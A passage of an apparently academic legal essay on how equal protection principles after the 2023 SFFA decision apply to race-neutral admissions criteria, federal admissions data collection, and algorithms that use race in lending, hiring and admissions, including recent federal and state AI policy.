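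Bernstein (2023), in *Students for Fair Admissions and the End of Racial Classification*, instead reads the Court as holding that the racial categories the federal government adopted in the 1970s are too arbitrary to be constitutional. If so, the decision threatens many programs outside education that use the same categories. This reading also seems to imply that a university with finer categories would have a stronger legal position, but the Court's passages about stereotypes and burdens do not support that.

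Perhaps the Court never settled on one idea. Kohler-Hausmann argues in *What Did SFFA Ban?* that nobody knows precisely what the decision prohibited. Roberts wrote that admissions may not "depend" on race, "turn on" it or be "based on" it, and that staff may not "consider" it. These are different tests. An admissions reader who credits Robin for resisting a racist counselor has considered race in some sense, because the story can't be understood without it, but may not have based the decision on Robin's race.

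In *Conceptual Gerrymandering in SFFA* (2025), David Simson, who had earlier criticized the Court's moderates for giving in to white resentment, links the justices' handling of concepts to how others have since used the decision. He judges the opinions by standards of judicial craft that people who disagree about the results can share, and he calls the executive branch's recent use of the case "weaponization." Whether or not that word is fair, officials can enforce whichever reading they prefer if the justices leave unclear whether an opinion forbids a classification, a motive or an effect.

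### Neutral criteria chosen for their racial effect

The ambiguity matters most when a school never looks at an applicant's race but chooses its criteria because they will produce a more diverse class. Suppose a college can measure disadvantage by family income or by family wealth. The gap between Black and white families is larger in wealth than in income, so a preference for low-wealth applicants will admit more Black students. Two colleges could adopt the same wealth preference and admit the same students, one because it thinks wealth measures hardship better and the other because it wants to raise Black enrollment.

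Someone who applies anticlassification only to the text of a rule would object to neither college. Someone who applies it more strictly would object to the second, because it set out to distribute places by race and did so indirectly. Both may be acceptable under antibalkanization, because neither college labels anyone by race and a rejected applicant can see only that wealth counted.

Hellman (2024) observes in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* that equal protection doctrine suggests conflicting answers about whether government may use neutral means to pursue diversity. Courts have long held that government may not use race if neutral means would achieve diversity, which implies that it may use those means for that purpose. But courts also strike down neutral rules that officials adopted with a discriminatory purpose, such as literacy tests meant to stop Black citizens from voting.

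Hellman resolves the conflict by separating two prohibitions: government may not treat people differently by race, and it may not act with intent to harm. She argues that each has its own moral basis, so courts are wrong to combine them into a third prohibition on intending to select by race. The literacy test is unlawful because its drafters meant to harm Black voters. A college's policy of preferring low-wealth applicants to enroll more Black students is lawful because it treats nobody differently by race and the college intends no harm.

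Roberts's remark that admissions are zero-sum poses a difficulty for Hellman's argument. If places are limited, a college that intends to admit more students from some groups knows it will admit fewer from others. The argument therefore depends on a distinction between aiming at that loss and accepting it. The Supreme Court drew such a distinction in 1979, when it required proof that officials acted "because of," and not merely "in spite of," a policy's adverse effects on a group. The distinction is sound in principle, but applying it depends heavily on what officials were thinking.

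The best-known test concerns Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Fairfax County, Virginia. In 2020 the school board dropped the entrance exams. It guaranteed places for the top students at each middle school, up to 1.5 percent of the eighth grade, and gave credit for circumstances such as low family income. The staff who read the applications did not know applicants' race. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73 to 54 percent the next year, while the share going to low-income students rose from under 1 percent to about a quarter.

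A group of parents called the Coalition for TJ sued, and a trial judge ruled in 2022 that the board had set out to change the school's racial makeup at Asian Americans' expense. An appeals court reversed that ruling 2 to 1 in May 2023. It noted that Asian Americans were about 49 percent of applicants and received 54 percent of offers, so they did better than average under the new rules. The coalition wanted the court to compare Asian Americans' results with those from the year before.

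Neither comparison is neutral. If last year's results are always the baseline, a board would injure the groups that lost places whether it introduced an exam or abolished one. But if a group has no claim as long as it still does better than average, a board could deliberately cut any successful group down to its share of the applicants. Justice Samuel Alito made this second objection in February 2024, when he and Thomas dissented from the Supreme Court's decision not to hear the case. An intent test like Hellman's doesn't require choosing a baseline, but it would require a closer look at the board, two of whose members had exchanged text messages acknowledging that some of the debate had an anti-Asian feel.

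The case is a warning for antibalkanization. The board used the kind of method Kennedy had recommended in 2007, with no racial labels, and still faced years of litigation from families who believed it had acted against them because of their race. Race remains visible under a neutrally worded policy when a board debates the racial results in public.

The justices who ended racial preferences have written in favor of race-neutral substitutes. Kavanaugh repeated Justice Scalia's 1989 remark that governments can undo past discrimination in ways that "do not involve classification by race." Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed to evidence that Harvard could nearly match its racial makeup by giving poor applicants half the boost it gave recruited athletes and ending preferences for the children of donors, alumni and faculty. *Race-Neutrality, Baselines, and Ideological Jujitsu After Students for Fair Admissions*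 uses earlier statements of this kind by conservative justices to argue that race-conscious but facially neutral policies should count as race-neutral.

The Justice Department took the stricter view in its July 2025 guidance for recipients of federal money. It warned that a neutral criterion becomes unlawful if an institution uses it as a substitute for race or intends it to favor a racial group. Its examples included recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial composition, and asking applicants about obstacles they have overcome in a way that favors those whose stories are tied to race. The department can cite Roberts's warning that the Constitution "deals with substance, not shadows." But its position is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's approval of attendance zones drawn with race in mind, and it casts doubt on essay questions like those Roberts allowed.

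The guidance did not bind the courts, but it gave college lawyers a reason to keep the word "diversity" out of memos, since a criterion's legality might depend on why somebody chose it. Universities had to leave the weight of race unstated under the 2003 rule, and the department's view makes it safer for them to leave their purpose unstated. The public therefore can't find out the real reasons for an admissions policy any more easily than before.

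### Compelled disclosure

The government began to demand far more data from universities, even as they had reason to say less about their motives. On August 7, 2025, President Trump ordered the Education Department to expand its annual college surveys within 120 days to track the "consideration of race in higher education admissions." The result was the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS). Federal judge Saylor describes its requirements in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

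Selective four-year colleges must report how many people applied, were admitted and enrolled, by race and sex. They must break these counts down further by test scores, high school grades, family income and parents' education. They must also report financial aid, graduation rates, and figures for graduate programs by field of study. In the first year, they also had to cover the six previous years to give the Education Department a baseline from before the Harvard decision. The department said it might use the data to decide where to enforce the law. A college that fails to report risks fines of up to $71,545 per violation and the loss of federal student aid.

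Seventeen states sued in March 2026, arguing that the department had turned a statistical survey into a law enforcement tool. Saylor rejected that argument on April 3, writing that Congress had authorized the department to collect data by race and that one of the main reasons to collect it is to find possible discrimination. But he blocked the survey for those states' public colleges because the department had put it together in a "rushed and chaotic manner" to meet the president's deadline. The department had skipped its usual expert review and changed the reporting templates twice while colleges were filling them in. It was also dismantling itself at the time. The states said the office running the survey had gone from about 100 employees to 3, while the government said 13 remained.

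On April 24 Saylor extended the order to 178 more colleges, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Colleges Excused From Federal Admissions Diversity Survey* (2026). He declined to suspend the survey nationwide, so it stayed in effect for more than 2,000 institutions outside the lawsuit, according to the law firm Ogletree. The department then asked him to return the survey to it so that it could add to its reasons without withdrawing the survey. The states opposed this request, and National Law Review's *Massachusetts and Other States Sued the U.S. Department of Education* (2026) reports that Saylor was to hear it on July 21.

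The first round of data is unlikely to be good. Alonso (2026), in *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome*, reports on a survey of 596 institutions, published in September. Only 17 percent had all seven years of undergraduate data. Some had not kept records on applicants who never enrolled, which are needed to see who was turned away. Eighty-seven percent of respondents said that unclear definitions had made the work harder.

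The Justice Department also sued Harvard for documents to ensure that the university had stopped using affirmative action (ABC News, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Harvard over federal demand for admissions data*, 2026). A judge dismissed the suit on November 2, 2026. The dismissal was procedural, according to Harvard Magazine's *Judge Dismisses Case Demanding Harvard Admissions Data* (2026), because the government had not taken the required steps before suing. The government may file again (Quinn, *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed*, 2026).

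### What the figures can prove

Before 2023, supporters of the milder form of anticlassification had little need for disclosure, because a judge could learn from a college's rules whether it gave race a fixed weight. Every college's rules are now supposed to ignore race, so a violation will not appear in them, and anyone who wants to enforce the ban has to look for violations in the admissions results.

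But a gap in the results can have an innocent cause. Suppose a college ignores race and gives a preference to low-income applicants, admitting 30 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else. Among applicants in one band of test scores, its figures might look like this:

| Applicants | Low-income | Others | Admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 120 | 80 | 36 + 8 = 44 | 22% |
| White | 160 | 640 | 48 + 64 = 112 | 14% |

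The college treats the two groups identically, but a table of admission rates by race and test score still shows a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap would disappear if the table also divided applicants by income. But no table could remove a gap that came from essays about overcoming discrimination, which the Court allows universities to credit. And the smaller the groups a college reports, the closer it comes to publishing facts about particular people, a risk that many institutions raised with the department. An investigator can use the figures to decide where to look, but they can't establish that a college broke the law.

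Enforcing colorblindness this way also requires a good deal of attention to race. To find out whether a college sorted applicants by race, the government has to sort every applicant by race itself, using the kind of categories Roberts had just criticized as imprecise. A defender of anticlassification can fairly reply that counting people by race gives nobody an advantage, but the administration has not applied that reasoning evenly. In the same year, it stopped requiring states to record the race of bidding firms' owners in its transportation program, which had used the figures mainly to justify racial preferences.

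On the antibalkanization view, honest figures could again calm people who had assumed something worse. But a headline about the 8-point gap could also persuade people that a college still used a preference when it did not. Garcia (2026), in *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges*, argues that much depends on who interprets the numbers and for what purpose. An agency looking for targets will present them differently from a college trying to explain itself. An annual release of admission rates by race would also keep the subject in the news, which was Mishkin's objection to quotas.

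Yet antibalkanization also gives a reason to publish admissions figures by race. Without them, nobody can judge whether the path to leadership is as visibly open as O'Connor wanted. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced its first class chosen after the decision, Black students made up 5 percent of it, down from an average of about 13 percent in recent years. Someone who worries only about resentment among white or Asian American applicants might wish the institute had not published that figure, but anyone who also worries about Black students' estrangement would need to know it. They would then have few lawful ways to change the share of Black students.

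## How each principle judges algorithms that use race

A selection model is a formula that turns facts about a person into a score, usually predicting something like job performance or loan repayment. In machine learning, software works out the formula from records of past cases (training data), so any prejudice in those records carries over into the scores. Bent mentions a recruiting model that Amazon abandoned because it consistently rated men above women.

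Removing race from an algorithm's data does not eliminate racial gaps in its results, because other facts stand in for race. In a segregated city, for example, a zip code is a good clue to a person's race. Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, reports that computer scientists agree on this, though they disagree about how to define fairness. A developer who wants to narrow a racial gap therefore has to know people's race at some stage. Anticlassification and antibalkanization differ over which stages matter.

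### Where race can enter a model

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants and finds that one racial group qualifies less often than another. It could use race to narrow the gap in several ways:

- set a separate cutoff for each group;
- rescale the scores within each group, as the US Employment Service did when it race-normed its aptitude test;
- give the model each applicant's race as an input, so that the formula can weigh race itself or weigh other facts differently by race;
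- use race only during training, when software can test draft formulas for racial gaps and adjust them, so that the finished formula never receives an applicant's race;
- build several models that ignore race and have staff choose the one with the smallest gap.

Legal scholars call such adjustments algorithmic affirmative action, though they disagree about whether the name fits all of them.

The criterion under anticlassification is whether a person's race changes how they are treated. With software, one can test this by changing only an applicant's recorded race and rerunning the model. Antibalkanization is concerned with how visible race is to the people affected.

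| Where race enters | Anticlassification: does a person's own race change the result? | Antibalkanization: how visible is race? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs | Yes, so objectionable | Obvious to anyone who learns the cutoffs, so objectionable |
| Rescaled scores | Yes, so objectionable | Hidden in a conversion table, so tolerable until someone finds it |
| Race as an input | Yes, for some people; the milder version may accept it if the weight varies with the file | No single number to see, but people may learn that race was used |
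| Training only | No, so acceptable unless purpose matters | Barely visible, so usually acceptable |
| Choice among finished models | No, so acceptable unless purpose matters | Barely visible unless officials debate it in public |

Anticlassification and antibalkanization differ most on rules that quietly treat people differently by race. A lender that privately rescales scores by race classifies people as much as one that posts two cutoffs on its website, but it causes less resentment. Antibalkanization therefore favors the less candid lender, as it favored the imaginary college that secretly added 20 points.

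### A loan cutoff in numbers

Suppose that 100 people in group A and 100 in group B would repay a loan if they got one. The lender approves anyone who scores above 600, which includes 80 of the good borrowers in group A but only 50 of those in group B. If it lowers the cutoff to 560 for group B alone, 30 more good borrowers qualify and the figure becomes 80 in both groups. Computer scientists call this figure the true positive rate, and they call the aim of equalizing it "equal opportunity." (A real lender has to estimate it, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

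If two applicants both score 580, the one in group B gets a loan and the one in group A does not, only because of their groups. Ho and Xiang observe that if the scores came from Michigan's 150-point admissions index, nobody could tell this method from affirmative action. A score *s* is above 560 exactly when *s* + 40 is above 600, so the lower cutoff has the same effect as a 40-point bonus. A court that banned the bonus but allowed the cutoff would be regulating only how the lender writes its rule.

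The loan case is less harmful than *Gratz* in one respect. Michigan had a limited number of places, but if a lender can fund everyone who qualifies, the rejected applicant in group A loses nothing, because the lender would have refused her under a single cutoff too. This makes no difference under strict anticlassification, because the unequal treatment is itself the wrong. It should make some difference under antibalkanization, since nobody has lost a loan. But the applicant can see that she would have qualified in the other group, and she may easily conclude that she was refused because of that group's cutoff. Liu described the same mistake in admissions, though it is even clearer here.

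The lender also has to decide which kind of equality it wants. Suppose that each group also includes 100 people who would default.

| | Group A, cutoff 600 | Group B, cutoff 600 | Group B, cutoff 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay and get a loan | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Would default and get a loan | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Share of borrowers who default | 20% | 17% | 24% |

The lower cutoff gives good borrowers in both groups the same chance, but borrowers in group B now default more often than those in group A. An applicant in group A could fairly say that the lender accepts risks from others that it will not accept from her. A cutoff of 560 for everyone would address that complaint. It might raise group A's figure to 92 and leave a gap of 12 instead of 30, but more borrowers would default.

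The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to private lenders, although equal protection does not. Ho and Xiang conclude that separate cutoffs for each race would violate the act's ban on race-based credit decisions.

### When race changes what another fact means

Ho and Xiang's other main example uses race to make predictions more accurate. A technology company predicts candidates' job performance from résumés and transcripts, including the number of elective computer science courses they took. Minority students took fewer of these courses, partly because they felt alienated in them. The number of courses taken is associated with better performance among majority candidates but is almost unrelated to performance among minority candidates.

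Here are some invented predictions for such a company, on a 100-point scale:

| Elective courses | Model without race | Model with race, majority candidate | Model with race, minority candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62 | 60 | 70 |
| 6 | 78 | 80 | 70 |

Including race improves accuracy here, but whether it helps minority candidates depends on the company's cutoff. If the company interviews everyone with a prediction of 65 or more, the model without race turns away minority candidates with two courses, although they would perform at 70 on average. The model with race corrects this mistake, but it also lowers the prediction for a minority candidate with six courses from 78 to 70. If the company raised its cutoff to 75, this model would exclude every minority candidate until the company found facts that did predict their performance.

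This model is closer to holistic review than separate cutoffs are. Race raises one minority candidate's score and lowers another's, depending on the rest of the file. Eidelson's graduate committee similarly read the same record differently for a Black woman and a white man. The milder version of anticlassification therefore gives the company some reason to prefer this model to a flat bonus.

The model's predictions are based only on what is true of minority candidates on average. Suppose Robin, a minority candidate, took six computer science courses, loved them and learned a great deal. The courses would not raise Robin's predicted performance, because they did not predict performance for other members of Robin's group. This is close to the wrong the pension department did to individual women in *Manhart*. An admissions reader can ask what the courses meant to Robin, but the model can use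 that information only if someone has recorded it.

Bent gives a parallel example without software. A city promotes firefighters using a written exam and a field test, each worth half the total. It finds that the written exam predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, and that the reverse is true of the field test. The city would like to weight the written exam at 75 percent for white candidates and 25 percent for everyone else. The 1991 ban on race-norming forbids this. But Kim suggests that a hiring model may not count as a test under that ban if it relies on existing facts, such as those on a résumé, rather than performance on assigned tasks. If so, an employer could lawfully use race-specific weights in such a model that it could not use for exams.

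In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed separate formulas for men and women in predicting whether defendants would reoffend, because a single formula would have overestimated the risk for women. The defendant did not make an equal protection claim, so the decision is weak evidence of how a court would rule on the constitutional question. Ho and Xiang warn that if courts had been more lenient toward women, fewer women would have been reconvicted for the same conduct, and the separate formulas would preserve that bias.

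Ho and Xiang also use narrow tailoring to argue against colorblindness. In the hiring example, a model that ignores race can be both less accurate and less fair than one that uses it. They argue that if government must choose the least harmful means to its purpose, ignoring race will rarely qualify. This argument about means is sound, but a court compares means only after the government has shown a compelling purpose, and the Supreme Court has never accepted better predictions as a compelling reason to classify people by race.

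### One input among many

A company might defend a model with hundreds of inputs by comparing it with Michigan's law school, where race was one factor among many. Ho and Xiang doubt that any court would accept this defense. Michigan's college also combined race with grades, test scores, residence and other factors, and it lost in court. Since nearly every machine-learning model has many inputs, the defense would make almost any use of race lawful.

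The number of inputs also doesn't measure how much influence each one has. Suppose a credit model has 200 inputs, and race moves an applicant's score by 40 points while the other 199 together move it by at most 30. Race can then outweigh all the other inputs combined.

In some corrections, race is not a factor in the usual sense at all. A developer can tell the software to find the most accurate formula for which the true positive rates of groups A and B differ by no more than 2 percentage points:

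minimize prediction error, subject to |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| ≤ 0.02.

This requirement, known as a fairness constraint, can affect the weight of every input. Calling race "one factor" would then understate its role.

Explicit weights make the defense easier to check. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) argues that people who make selections can hide their reasons or be mistaken about them, while investigators can examine a model's data and goal and rerun it with one fact changed. A model can also reveal trade-offs, such as how much predicted performance an employer gives up for a more diverse workforce. These benefits depend on rules requiring organizations to keep the model and its data and let investigators examine them.

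An expert with access to a lender's model could tell the applicant who scored 580 that she would have received a loan if the lender had recorded a different race. The economists in the Harvard case could not identify the individual applicants whom race had affected. For a supporter of anticlassification, this test is a better way to enforce the ban than comparing admission rates by race. Antibalkanization becomes harder to satisfy, because an unstated weight in software stays secret only until someone obtains the model. That person can then tell each rejected applicant whether race changed the decision, which applicants could not learn under holistic review.

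### Whether every correction is discrimination

Ho and Xiang expect courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action and to apply strict scrutiny when government uses them, so they turned to the contracting cases for a justification. Kim thinks this starting point is wrong, because a correction needs a special justification only if it discriminates against someone, and many corrections do not.

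Her clearest cases concern bad data. Suppose supervisors consistently gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. An employer that removes those ratings before training a promotion model does so because of their racial effect. Some white employees may lose an advantage, but they were never entitled to be compared with others on biased ratings.

Another remedy is to change what the model predicts. Kim describes a study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a model that selected patients for extra medical care. Its designers had used predicted spending as a measure of need. Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients, so a Black patient with the same score as a white patient was usually sicker. When the researchers had the model predict chronic conditions instead, it remained similarly accurate and the racial gap shrank substantially.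 The new model did not need patients' race as an input.

Antibalkanization permits both corrections, since nobody affected has been sorted by race. An objection under anticlassification would have to be based on the designers' purpose rather than the model itself. That would mean keeping a known error because the people who found it were looking for racial bias, which is hard to defend.

Kim supports her argument with *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which a man lost a job to a woman after the employer had advertised nationally to attract a diverse pool. A federal appeals court ruled that having to compete with a larger number of qualified people was not a legal harm. By contrast, Kim thinks an employer would probably break the law if it selected the top tenth of each racial group to produce proportional results.

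Using race only in training falls between these cases. Some scholars and vendors consider it a safe compromise, since the finished model cannot treat two otherwise identical people differently because of race. Kim is more cautious, because a developer who wanted to exclude Black applicants could use their race in training to find close proxies for it. The result would be illegal even though the finished model did not take race as an input.

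Substitutes for race can also be imprecise when the aim is to help. Suppose software designed to close a gap gives applicants points for living in a mostly Black zip code. White residents would get the points, while Black applicants from elsewhere would not. This resembles the attendance zones that Justice Kennedy approved in the Seattle case, because the points depend on a person's address rather than their race. But an applicant who learns of the bonus may find it as suspicious as North Carolina's strangely shaped district.

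Kim's most original argument is that a rejected applicant often cannot show that she would have succeeded if the designers had ignored race. There is no single correct model to compare a fairer one against. Developers choose among data sources, goals and methods, and equally accurate models often give the same person different results. Researchers have found that removing one person from the training data can change the result for someone else. On this view, to test causation one should ask what the designers would otherwise have built, rather than change the recorded race in the finished model.

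This argument works well when a lender is choosing among finished models. If it has ten equally accurate models that ignore race, nobody has a right to the one that favors them. The argument works less well if the lender had already chosen a model, looked at the racial results and switched, because the first model's results show what would have happened without the switch. The same problem arose when New Haven discarded a promotion test for firefighters. Kim replies that the firefighters had relied on the test and studied for it, whereas loan applicants don't rely on or study for a lender's model.

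The argument is weakest when the finished model uses an applicant's race. In the hiring example, a majority candidate with two courses gets 60 and a minority candidate with the same transcript gets 70. The company can say that another model might also have rejected the majority candidate, but Michigan could have said the same about its index. Unequal treatment is enough for a legal injury, as it is in admissions. After Kim wrote, the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that race may never count against an applicant, which makes this part of her position harder to maintain.

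Bent treats an employer's use of race in a fairness constraint as likely disparate treatment and looks for a defense in *Weber* and *Johnson*, so the employer would have to meet those decisions' test for a voluntary affirmative action plan. Kim objects that this makes employers justify even removing a bias, which may discourage them from looking for one. She has a similar complaint about Ho and Xiang's approach, which requires a government to prove its own past discrimination, because few agencies would willingly collect evidence that could be used to sue them.

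Kim is more convincing about corrections to data and goals, and Ho and Xiang are more convincing about cutoffs and rescaled scores. Each side reached its general conclusion partly by concentrating on the methods that support it.

### Federal policy and state laws in late 2026

Disparate impact law gave organizations a strong reason to correct their models, because they could be liable for racial gaps they had not intended. In April 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as the law allows and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority, in an order titled *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for recipients of federal money. Neither step could repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII.

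Another order that December created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," including unintended disparities. xAI's grounds were free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to National Law Review. The department joined the suit on April 24, in its first challenge to a state AI law.

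The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated equal protection both by making companies prevent unintended disparities and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. According to Gibson (2026), the argument in *xAI v. Weiser* against the duty to prevent disparities was that every model produces some, so companies that fear liability will adjust results group by group until doing so becomes the standard for compliance. The risk is real, but a company can often narrow a gap by fixing its data or changing what it predicts, and neither requires it to treat anyone differently by race.

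The exemption was narrower than the department's description suggests. *Colorado 2024 SB205 Enrolled* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) excluded from algorithmic discrimination the use of a system solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." The exemption plainly covered a model that places job advertisements where more Black engineers will see them, which resembles the targeted recruiting that Kennedy thought lawful. It is less clear whether a lender that lowered group B's cutoff to 560 would have been "expanding" its pool of customers. If so, Colorado would have exempted the kind of rule that *Gratz* forbade public colleges to use, though federal credit law would still have prohibited it.

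No court has decided these questions. On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination, CFO Dive reports, which removes both the duty and the diversity exemption. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that companies will no longer have to assess their systems' impact or run programs to manage the risks. Colorado's ordinary antidiscrimination laws still apply to decisions made with software. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit was still pending in early October and that the state's attorney general had scheduled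 a hearing on rules for the new act.

*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal still singled out the law after its repeal. The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with such state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The warning assumes that the uncorrected output is the accurate one. That is doubtful for the medical model, whose original scores understated Black patients' needs.

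Other states have taken different approaches to the same issues. Virginia's legislature passed a bill in 2025 with a diversity exemption much like Colorado's, but the governor vetoed it. That year Texas adopted a law against AI systems designed to discriminate unlawfully. Under that law, a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. According to Mills, Connecticut made explicit in October 2026 that an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated system.

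Colorado's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, will also affect how visible race is. It requires an employer that rejects someone with the help of such software to explain within 30 days what part the software played. On request, the employer must also identify the categories and sources of personal data it used, apart from trade secrets and other protected information. If the model uses race as an input, a rejected applicant may therefore learn that race counted but not how much. That may be the worst amount to disclose for someone worried about resentment, because people who know only that a preference exists often assume it is large. If the employer used race only in training, the finished model has no racial data about the applicant, and the notice may not mention race.

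## Whether antibalkanization would require a human decision-maker

Colorado requires its new notice only when software has helped an employer reject someone. An employer that doesn't want to tell applicants that race counted could therefore leave the decision to a person, and antibalkanization seems to favor doing so. In one sentence near the end of their essay, Ho and Xiang write that antibalkanization "could ultimately imply the right to a human decision" in affirmative action, meaning that a person rather than an automated system would have to decide. They think this would cause society to lose much of what it could gain from AI, including a better understanding of bias.

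### The missing steps

Ho and Xiang leave out most of the reasoning. A plausible reconstruction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A racial preference is acceptable only if the people who lose by it cannot see that race decided their cases.
2. If an algorithm applies the preference, someone can read or measure what race did in each case.
3. If a person applies it, nobody can.
4. So a person must apply it.

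The first premise is too strong for public contracting, where losing bidders could often see exactly what they had lost because of a preference. It better fits diversity programs like the Michigan law school's. US universities can no longer run such programs, but the argument still matters for employers' voluntary plans, for other countries, and for the credit that admissions readers may give to essays about race.

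There is also a gap between the first two premises, because one is about what rejected applicants see and the other is about what somebody could find out. A rejected applicant can't see a model on a company's private server any more than a committee's discussion. To close the gap, one has to add that people will eventually find out whatever they can. That is plausible for a public university, since a philosophy professor obtained Michigan's secret admissions tables under a freedom of information law. It is less plausible for a private lender that treats its model as a trade secret.

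Antibalkanization therefore supports a right to a human decision only where courts or regulators can inspect the model. Awkwardly, this means every rule that makes software easier to inspect gives supporters of antibalkanization another reason not to use the software.

### Rerunning a model

A model's use of race can stay hidden even when the model itself is disclosed. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, contains billions of numerical weights, none of them labeled "race." A rejected applicant who read the whole file would not learn whether the model had used race.

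But people can test a model without reading it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a candidate who scored 28.1 and was rejected. The candidate came from a standard set of census records, not from a real employer. When the auditors neutralized the facts that stood in for sex, age and race, the score rose to 66.3, enough to advance. The auditors attributed 9.83 points of the loss to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race. This breakdown could calm a candidate who blamed race alone, since race was the smallest of the three factors.

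The test works less well when a model reads prose, because race may show in a dialect, a club or a neighborhood as well as in a name that an auditor can change. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who sent language models more than 14.8 million prompts. Different signals of the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways, so the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. Robin's essay about the counselor who steered Black students away from physics is an extreme case, because an auditor couldn't make Robin white without changing something else in the essay.

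Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Imagine that an auditor runs Robin's file 100 times as written and 100 times with a different name, and the model recommends admission 62 times with the original name and 48 times with the other. Robin's own name raised the chance of a recommendation by about 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about the same size, but nobody can say that it decided Robin's case.

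Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave two small language models fictional college applications with names that suggested the applicant's race. They found a part of each model's internal activity that tracked race. In 74 to 85 percent of cases, replacing this activity with that from another applicant's file had the same effect on the decision as changing the name. Averaging the race-related activity across applicants reduced one model's racial bias by 37 to 57 percent, but this correction could fail when they reworded the prompt.

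The second premise is therefore true of a scoring formula but only partly true of a language model. This weakens the case for requiring a human decision-maker, because a model that reads an application as a committee does is nearly as vague about race. Someone who valued the committee only for its vagueness would have little reason to prefer it to the model.

### What one can learn about human readers

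The third premise is false for groups of decisions, as the Harvard trial showed. Kizilcec (2023) used machine learning to predict a selective US institution's decisions on 14,915 applicants, and the predictions became substantially worse without protected attributes such as race and gender. Experiments can measure human bias more directly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes one in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants with distinctively white names were 1.6 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names.

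The premise is true of a single decision. A committee that has rejected Dale cannot forget the file and judge it again with a different race, and a second committee would be made up of different people. If antibalkanization objects only to knowledge about individual cases, human judgment prevents that knowledge in a way that most software does not.

This ignorance may not prevent conflict, though. In the earlier example, a college's preference displaced 120 of the 8,200 rejected applicants from outside the preferred group. With human readers, all 8,200 may suspect that they lost a place because of race. If a model had made the decisions, the college could rerun it without the preference, refill the class and truthfully tell 8,080 of them that they would have been rejected anyway. The other 120 would learn that they had a real grievance, but requiring a human decision-maker to keep them from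 knowing would also deny reassurance to about 67 times as many people.

Whether that trade reduces resentment depends on how angry the 120 would be and whether the others would believe the college. Nobody has measured either, so a defender of antibalkanization can't assume that a human decision-maker would cause less resentment.

### A person who approves the scores

At many institutions, software makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. Ho and Xiang doubt that this would satisfy the admissions cases. In a footnote they argue that a person would help only by rebalancing the model's predictions "in their head" on the basis of race or another protected attribute, as admissions staff once did. A reviewer who approves every score adds nothing, because the model's weight for race still determines the result in each case and an auditor can still rerun the model.

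However, rebalancing can be detected if the university keeps applicants' scores. Suppose a model that ignores race scores Dale at 88 and Robin at 84, and a reviewer with one place left admits Robin. Dale's lawyer can use the scores to show that someone overrode a 4-point lead. After a few thousand such decisions, a statistician could estimate how many points the reviewers thought race was worth.

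A human veto is therefore not enough for antibalkanization. The person would have to decide without a recorded score, which rules out much advisory software as well as automated decisions and so means giving up more than Ho and Xiang's sentence suggests.

The conclusion that antibalkanization requires a human decision-maker is also too broad. In the Texas program that the Supreme Court upheld in 2016, people considered race when they scored each file, but the final decision depended on a cutoff. At most, the argument requires a person at the step where race is considered.

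Adding a person can also change what a model's design does. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, analyze a reviewer who has mistaken beliefs about two groups. Say the reviewer thinks the groups' average performance differs by *δ* points, while the true difference is *Δ*. If the software reports one average for both groups combined, the reviewer adjusts both estimates equally and still believes in a gap of *δ*. If it reports an average for each group, the reviewer's gap becomes, apart from random error,

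(1 − *w*)*δ* + *wΔ*,

where *w* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the reviewer gives the software. (This assumes that the reviewer's beliefs about the two groups are independent and equally firm.) A reviewer who believes in a 10-point gap when the true one is 2 points, and who gives the software half the weight, ends with a gap of 10 if the software ignores group membership and 6 if it does not.

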